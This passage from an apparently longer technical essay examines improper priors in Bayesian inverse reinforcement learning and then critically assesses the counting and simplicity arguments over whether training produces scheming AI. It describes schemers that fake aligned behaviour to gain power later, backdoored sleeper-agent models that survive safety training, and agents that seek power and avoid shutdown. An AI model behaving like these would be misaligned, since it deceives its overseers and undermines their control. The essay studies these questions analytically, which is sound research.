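Now let *r*₂ be uniform between 0 and 10. Action 1 can be better only if *r*₂ is below 1, which has probability 1/10, and then it is better half the time. Action 1 is therefore optimal with probability 5%, and the odds have gone from even to 19 to 1 against it. Both priors are proper and flat, and neither range follows from the agent's behaviour.

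### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. The Bayesian version starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on that behaviour. If the prior is flat and unbounded, the posterior can be improper however much behaviour we observe.

Consider the same choice between two actions, made by the kind of agent that Kang describes. It chooses action 1 with probability

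*e*^(*r*₁) / (*e*^(*r*₁) + *e*^(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* = *r*₁ − *r*₂.

The behaviour depends only on the difference *d* between the two rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100, so the data never reduce the weight of high rewards relative to low ones. The posterior has the same weight at every average level of reward from minus infinity to infinity, so its total weight is infinite.

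We can remove this problem by setting *r*₂ to zero and using a flat prior on *d*. But this prior is equivalent to J. B. S. Haldane's prior for success rates, so the posterior is still improper until the agent has chosen each action at least once, and a well-trained agent may always choose the same action. After 19 choices of action 1 and one of action 2, the probability that action 2 is better is 1 in 524,288.

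Under a uniform prior, the posterior over reward functions can still be improper if we assume that the agent always acts optimally. The reward functions that make a policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and they still do when multiplied by any positive number. These functions therefore fill an infinite volume, unless every one of them makes some other policy equally good. Amin and Singh add a minimum and a maximum reward, which makes the volume finite. The posterior is then proper, but the conclusion may depend on those limits, as it did with the two actions.

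### Three ways to repair the distribution

One repair is to choose a single canonical reward function from each equivalence class. Amin and Singh shift and scale the rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Kang describes a method from economics that sets the reward of one action in each state to zero. The agent above chooses action 1 80% of the time, so *d* is ln 4, and setting *r*₂ to zero makes *r*₁ about 1.39. Skalse and Abate remove the effects of shaping and of moving reward between next states, then divide by a measure of the reward function's size.

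If each canonical reward gets the total weight of its class, the odds between classes stay the same. Recalculating the weights from the canonical rewards alone may change those odds. For example, the canonical list 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 may need a longer program than 1, 2, 3, 4, so a simplicity prior could give the class less weight because of the representation we chose.

Spreading probability evenly over the canonical rewards does not settle which prior to use either. With two actions, there are three canonical rewards, one for each action being better and one for a tie. A tie then has probability 1/3, the same as each preference, whereas both flat priors above gave it probability zero.

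With three actions, the result also depends on the canonical form. If the middle action's reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under Amin and Singh's form, it has a 10% probability of being more than 90% of the way from the worst reward to the best. The probability is about 8.7% if we instead subtract the average, scale the three rewards so that their squares add up to one, and make every direction equally likely.

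The second repair keeps all the reward functions but uses a proper prior within each class. The probability of a reward function is then the probability of its class multiplied by its probability within the class. If the "touch the coin" class has probability 1/4, and the reward function that gives 1 point for the coin has probability 1/2 within that class, then that function has probability 1/8 overall. Adding more coin values divides the same 1/4 among more functions, so the odds between classes don't change. The odds within a class come entirely from the prior, and more observations of the same behaviour cannot correct them.

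The third repair is to compare policies instead of rewards, using the distribution that the network already provides. In the two-parameter network, under the Bayesian rule, "always right" is three times as probable as "follow the coin" after training, however many reward functions fit each policy.

| Repair | Odds between classes | Odds within a class |
|---|---|---|
| One canonical reward per class | Unchanged, if it gets the weight of the whole class | None, since only one reward is left |
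| A proper prior within each class | Unchanged | Depend entirely on that prior |
| Comparing policies only | Unchanged, if each policy stands for one class | None |

All three repairs depend on the environments we used to define the classes. Skalse and Abate show that for many standard models of behaviour, every reward function has a counterpart that fits the same behaviour but leads to very different behaviour when the discount factor or the environment changes.

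The shaped reward in the corridor is an example. It gave 9 points for entering cell 4 and took away 10 for leaving, and these cancelled when γ was 0.9. If γ is 0.5, the path from cell 3 to the coin is worth 9 + 0.5 × (1 − 10) = 4.5, but moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever is worth about 5.3. An agent with this reward would never touch the coin, while an agent with the original reward would still go straight to it.

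A network's policy is defined for every input it can receive, so the distribution over complete policies is still proper. But behaviour in training shows only part of that policy. To predict what a system will do in new situations, we therefore need either a policy that covers those situations or a reason to prefer one reward function over others that fit the training behaviour equally well.

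## Judging counting and simplicity arguments about scheming

A schemer is an AI system that scores well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In training, it can behave exactly like a system with the goal its developers intended. Judging which of the two is the more likely result of training therefore requires comparing their prior weights or finding some other reason to expect one over the other.

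Carlsmith compares schemers with three other kinds of system that score well. A training saint pursues the goal that the developers specified. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high score on the current task. The third kind has learned an unintended goal that happens to earn a top score. In the corridor, the saint wants to touch the coin, and a system of the third kind wants to reach the right end. A schemer might want as many coins as possible over the next century, and touch this one to get deployed.

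### Carlsmith's three arguments

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes the strict counting argument from Carlsmith's report. According to this argument, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to score well, while a very wide range of goals about the more distant future could motivate scheming. There are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so training will probably select a schemer if other things are equal.

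Carlsmith prefers a hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason to think training would avoid them. Carlsmith does not set probabilities in proportion to any count, but considers even a hazy sense that many goals lead to scheming "cause for alarm".

The simplicity argument starts from the same variety of goals. If almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming and training favours simple goals, training can select the simplest such long-term goal, while a non-schemer's goal has to meet stricter conditions. Carlsmith finds this less persuasive than the counting argument.

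All three arguments are about which goal a system has, assuming that it has goals, understands its situation, and would do well in training by scheming. Doubts about those assumptions are a separate matter.

### Counting goals directly

The strict counting argument compares the number of goals that could motivate scheming with the number that couldn't, but both numbers are infinite if any finite description can be a goal. "Own exactly *k* coins in a hundred years" gives a different goal that could motivate scheming for each *k*. "Touch the coin now, unless the corridor has exactly *k* cells" gives a different goal for each *k* above 5, and all of these goals are only about the current run and earn the maximum score in a five-cell corridor. We can match the two lists one to one, or match two schemer goals to each non-schemer goal, so weighting all goals equally does not give a definite ratio.

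If only one goal is the intended one, schemer goals outweigh it under every cutoff, but so does any other infinite class of goals, including those whose shortest description is longer than a billion bits. In *Uniform probability in cosmology*, Wenmackers (2023) connects the same problem with uniform probability to cosmologists' failure to find a uniquely well-motivated measure over universes.

The hazy argument avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a ratio, but it also leaves "substantial" weight undefined. Carlsmith illustrates it with Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to think he probably went to a Chinese restaurant. The probability is 91% if all restaurants are equally likely, but 33% if all cuisines are. Carlsmith admits that the answer can depend on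 how we divide up the possibilities. We prefer 91% because we know something about how people choose restaurants, and the dispute over scheming is about whether we know anything similar about training.

### The overfitting parody

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope wrote *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* in February 2024 as a reply to Carlsmith. They apply the counting argument to overfitting, where a network fits its training data but fails on new data. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By this reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit, because there are more ways to overfit than to generalize.

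Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

The training data contained 992 problems, which leaves about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions that get all of them right. The fraction of these that also get more than half of the other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute, but a simple upper bound puts it below one in 10^184,000,000. Networks do learn to add, which we would never see if training picked a function at random from those that fit the data.

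The parody passes the normalization check because the set of functions is finite, so giving each the same probability produces a valid distribution. But training doesn't follow that distribution. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, so an inability to overfit doesn't explain why the parody's prediction fails.

Carlsmith accepts that hazy reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, but thinks this would have been reasonable before anyone had seen the evidence. Suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting venues would have led us to guess a cinema, but Carlsmith sees little reason for this mistake to change our guess about the restaurant.

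This reply is weaker than it looks, because networks generalize on a great many tasks, not just one. That is strong evidence that training doesn't select kinds of functions in proportion to how many there are of each. But Carlsmith is right that this doesn't tell us whether training avoids schemers. To show that it does, we would need a property that networks which generalize share with non-schemers but not with schemers. Behaving similarly on old and new data isn't such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both.

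### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Hubinger instead counts infinite bitstrings that a universal machine reads as programs. A fraction 2^(−*n*) of these strings begin with a given program of *n* bits, so a short program accounts for more of them than a long one.

This reverses the prediction about addition. A program that stores the 992 training answers as a list needs about 14,000 bits for the answers alone. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits (an invented figure), it has at least 2^13,000 times the combined weight of all the programs that begin with the stored list, however many different things those programs do on the other pairs.

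According to Hubinger, the same method still supports the argument for scheming, because a schemer can work out the training answers from its goal and its understanding of the situation instead of storing them. Hubinger assumes that schemers and non-schemers have equally long programs for modelling the world and for planning, so only the goals differ. Let *a* be the length of the simplest aligned goal, *l* the number of bits that make a goal long-term, and *b* the number of further bits that specify the goal.

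Suppose *a* is 14, *l* is 10 and *b* is 8. Each schemer goal then takes 18 bits, so the aligned goal has 16 times the weight of any one of them. But there are 2^8 = 256 schemer goals, with a combined weight of 256 × 2^(−18) = 2^(−10), so together they outweigh the aligned goal by 16 to 1. In general, the schemer goals together outweigh the aligned goal if *l* is less than *a*, even if each of them is more complex than the aligned goal.

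Unlike a count of goals, this comparison has a definite answer even if there are infinitely many long-term goals, because the weights of self-delimiting programs have a finite sum. It is still fragile in three ways.

The lead is only 4 bits, and a change of machine that needs a 3-bit interpreter could change the odds by a factor of up to 2^6, which is enough to reverse them. Hubinger acknowledges that the machine can be chosen and suggests one whose prior generalizes about as well as real networks do. That would narrow the choice for predictions about data, but it may not help with goals. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that a bias towards simple patterns may help a network because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but there are no "true goals" for it to get right. Two machines could predict data equally well but differ in which goals are short.

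The result also depends on what we do with the weight lost to programs that never finish. Suppose only 8 of the 256 endings are programs that return a value, and the rest run forever. The working schemer goals then have a combined weight of 2^(−15), and the aligned goal is ahead by 2 to 1. If we give the lost weight to the working schemer goals instead of dropping it, the odds go back to 16 to 1 for scheming.

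Finally, the calculation includes every schemer goal but only the shortest program for an aligned one. If developers would be happy with many different goals, including those goals would increase the total weight on aligned goals.

### Whether the uniform measure exists

Belrose objected that "indifference over infinite bitstrings" makes no sense because it is "literally impossible to construct a normalized probability measure over infinite bitstrings" that gives each one the same probability. As worded, this is false, because the coin-flip measure does that. But the objection holds for finite bitstrings.

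Belrose added that Hubinger was using a measure that favours short programs, which is a substantive assumption and not indifference. Hubinger correctly answered that this preference follows from the coin flips. But the flips give a uniform distribution only over the machine's input. The machine turns that distribution into very unequal weights on goals, and a different machine would produce different weights. Calling the prior indifferent therefore doesn't justify the odds it gives, so Belrose's broader point holds.

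The prior for growing sequences, *M*, doesn't require programs to halt, yet it favours short programs just as strongly as a prior that does. A later reply in the thread under the essay was therefore wrong to blame the bias towards short programs on the halting requirement, although it's true that no algorithm can check in general whether a program halts. Programs that never halt cause the lost mass.

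Hubinger made a similar mistake about the essay by claiming that its analysis "does not yield any well-defined mathematical object at all". Belrose replied that the analysis counted functions on a finite set of numbers, which is well defined. Each side had wrongly accused the other of using a measure that doesn't exist.

Hubinger also suggested that we could count only algorithms of a fixed size, which avoids infinite totals. For example, if programs have exactly 1,000 bits and the machine ignores any bits it doesn't need, then 2^986 of them begin with the 14-bit aligned goal and 2^990 begin with the 10-bit opening for long-term goals, so the odds are 16 to 1 as before. A limit on running time would also remove the problem of halting. Even with both limits, we would still have to choose which fixed-size objects to count, and programs, circuits and network parameters could each give different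 odds.

| What has equal or random weight | Is the total finite? | Prediction about addition | Odds of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every finite description of a goal | No | None | Undefined |
| Every function that fits the training data | Yes | Overfits | Depend on how functions are matched to goals |
| Coin flips read by a universal machine | Yes, with some weight lost | Generalizes | Depend on the machine and the lost weight |
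| Programs of a fixed size | Yes | Generalizes, if the machine ignores spare bits | Depend on the programming language |
| A network's random starting parameters | Yes | Has to be measured | Unknown |

Belrose's remaining objection is that gradient descent works very differently from a search over programs. The mathematics of universal machines does not resolve this objection. Hubinger agreed that a simplicity prior doesn't fully describe real training, but considered it a reasonable first approximation because networks don't generally overfit.

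By the end of the exchange, Belrose and Hubinger were closer than their tone suggests. Belrose proposed that "lots of ways to do X" should mean that networks which do X have high measure, which is an empirical claim. Hubinger was willing to count over a network's actual parameters, but thought that nobody understood them well enough to do it. Random starting parameters give a proper probability distribution over functions, so the comparison has a definite meaning in principle. Neither estimated how much of that probability falls on schemers.

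### How much simplicity a schemer saves

Carlsmith tries to estimate the simplicity advantage and concludes that it is probably very small. If a trillion-parameter model uses 1% of its parameters to store at least 10,000 concepts comparable to honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters on average, or one millionth of the total.

Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs a concept of honesty to fake it. It can save only on the parameters that make a concept into a goal, which may encode little more than a pointer to something the model already represents. A pointer to one of 2^50 concepts needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, a schemer with the simplest possible pointer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

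Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most plausible is that simpler goals free up parameters the model can use to get reward in other ways, in which case 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves a goal's weight, a 50-bit saving multiplies the simpler goal's odds by 2^50, or about 10^15. If each extra bit divides the weight by only 2^0.01, the same saving multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The argument needs a measurement of how strongly training favours simpler goals per bit saved.

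The comparison also has to include the rest of the program. A schemer needs to reason about why a high score is useful and when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith suspects this could take extra parameters. If it took 60 bits, the schemer's 50-bit advantage would become a 10-bit disadvantage, and the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 against scheming under the prior that halves with each bit. Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goals.

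Simplicity arguments can also be circular. If "simpler" just means "more probable", training favours simple goals by definition, and we would need to know the probabilities before we could say which goals are simple. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity", and Belrose and Pope make nearly the same objection.

The argument implausibly predicts that if training strongly favours simple goals and nothing else matters, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal were to maximize hydrogen, as Carlsmith imagines, training would produce hydrogen maximizers even if every task had been about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and notes that goals connected with training may be simpler for the model to adopt. But the developers' intended goal and reward are also connected with training, so the same would apply to them.

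### Comparing rearrangements instead of choosing a prior

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues showed how to make claims about "most" goals without choosing a single prior. Suppose an agent can go left, where the run ends immediately, or right, where it can choose among three exits. We assign a different reward to each of the four possible outcomes and consider all 24 ways of rearranging those rewards. The highest reward is on the right in 18 of them, so going right is optimal three times as often as going left, whichever four rewards we started with.

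The same method works for priors. Any distribution over reward functions can be rearranged in 24 ways by permuting the outcomes it applies to. Left is more likely than right to contain the best outcome only if the outcome on the left has a probability above one half of being best. At most one outcome can have such a probability, and it is on the left in 6 of the 24 rearrangements. So whatever the prior, left is favoured in at most a quarter of the rearrangements. Turner and colleagues use results of this kind to argue that optimal agents tend to keep their options open, which usually means gaining power and avoiding being switched off.

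This avoids choosing one prior, but "most rearrangements" is still a count, and nothing guarantees that training belongs to the majority. If developers reward the agent for going left, the resulting prior gives most of its probability to goals that favour the left exit, which makes it one of the exceptions. Developers choose training methods for their results, so we shouldn't treat those methods as a random rearrangement.

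The method also breaks down if both directions lead to infinitely many outcomes. We can match every outcome on the left with a different outcome on the right and still have outcomes on the right to spare, which suggests that right is better. But we can do the same with left and right swapped. There are also infinitely many rearrangements, so "most rearrangements" has no fixed meaning, and no proper prior could treat infinitely many outcomes alike. We can still rearrange only four particular outcomes, which gives the same 3 to 1 comparison for someone who already knows that the best outcome is one of those four.

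Even in the finite case, the theorem is about what is optimal for a given reward function. It supports the premise that many different goals would give an agent a reason to seek power, but we can't infer from it how often training produces those goals.

### Objections that have nothing to do with normalization

Belrose and Pope's main philosophical objection is to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. For example, a falling die can have any orientation, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner. The principle also gives any event a probability of 50% if we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

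*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a more recent post, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. We draw a random chord of a circle and ask how likely it is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. The answers differ because "random" has no definite meaning until we specify how to draw the chord. Normalization isn't the problem, since all three distributions are proper.

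Carlsmith accepts that the principle has these problems, but asks what should replace it. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems sensible to give each resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer. The critics have not explained why this is reasonable while the hazy argument is not. One possible answer is that goals, unlike residents, can't be counted in any obvious way.

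The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. This restriction could rescue the argument for scheming if an AI system had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour. We could then count goals but not functions, and the overfitting parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope reject the view that goals are fundamental in this way, which they call "goal realism". In their view, a network learns many habits that suit particular situations, and people later describe some of these habits as a goal.

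They give the example of a hospital system that asks a language model for several treatment plans and picks the one that a second model rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Searching through more plans would find ones that fool the second model, such as cleaning the operating room forever without performing surgery, rather than a cunning campaign against lawsuits. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism is a fallback that matters only to someone who still accepts some form of indifference.

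Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. A person buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and an AI system that plans in a similar way would have goals in a strong enough sense to scheme. This seems right, but it doesn't justify the counting argument. Even if the system had a literal goal slot, training would still have to fill it, and we would need to know how before giving its possible contents equal weight.

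Objections about training dynamics concern how a network acquires its goal, which counting and simplicity arguments leave out because they compare only finished systems. Carlsmith also discusses two arguments for scheming that depend on the training process. In the first, a model develops a long-term goal early in training and then starts to scheme because of it. In the second, training pushes a half-formed goal towards the nearest one that earns a high score, and schemer goals may be so common that one of them is nearest. Judging either one requires evidence about how networks change during training, so neither the overfitting parody nor a proof about priors settles them.

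Belrose and Pope think the evidence about training counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Hubinger pointed to the Sleeper Agents experiments, in which researchers trained models to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger. Safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic in the thread objected that the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves, so the experiments don't show that it would arise naturally. Hubinger conceded that it was too strong to say the experiments "empirically disprove" the opposing view. The experiments show that large networks can keep this kind of behaviour once they have it, which weakens Belrose and Pope's case, but they don't show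 how often training would create it.

The coin experiment gives some evidence about ordinary mistakes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in a few percent of training levels largely stopped the agent from ignoring the coin, even though astronomically many other functions would have fit those levels equally well. But the agent had no understanding of its training, so it could not have schemed.

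Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting doesn't support a number that low, because rejecting a bad argument for scheming only returns us to whatever we believed without it. The estimate has to rest on the evidence about training, which they present only briefly. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a memo published soon afterwards, Turner also criticizes counting arguments but says that this doesn't prove scheming impossible. Matthew Barnett, who commented on the essay, also found the hazy counting argument weak, but thought it more plausible that developers would accidentally reward scheming, an argument that doesn't require counting goals.

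### The debate since 2024

People still make counting arguments, but fewer now defend a literal count of functions. A comment under Turner's memo points out that Hubinger and others associated with counting arguments never endorsed that version. The online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the argument briefly, saying that there are many ways to perform well in training, so an AI might not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue.

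Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this reasoning to a creationist argument. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, find that only a tiny fraction work, and conclude that nature could not have found one at random. The usual reply is that natural selection doesn't search at random. The comparison is fair to arguments that treat training as a random draw from all possible goals, but less fair to Carlsmith's, which covers only goals that already earn a high score. If schemers and saints score equally well, selection for high scores can't favor either, and any difference in how likely they are must come from training's other biases.

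In the discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one commenter avoids infinite sets by imagining an enormous transformer whose parameters have a fixed numerical precision, so the count has no problem with normalization. Some parameter settings would produce a superintelligent system, and the commenter expects only a vanishingly small fraction of those systems to be friendly. The post's author accepts this as a more reasonable starting point, but replies that most DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs. Evolution still produces legs easily, and we don't yet know how hard it is to make training produce friendly systems.

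The author accepts counting arguments as some evidence, but thinks they deserve less weight the further they are from how developers actually train systems. The commenter's figures, though only illustrative, support this view. The commenter puts the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at around one in 10^9999, but raises it to about 20% if developers build the network from a pretrained model and perhaps 50% after further training. Almost all of that change comes from assumptions about training, as the commenter agrees.
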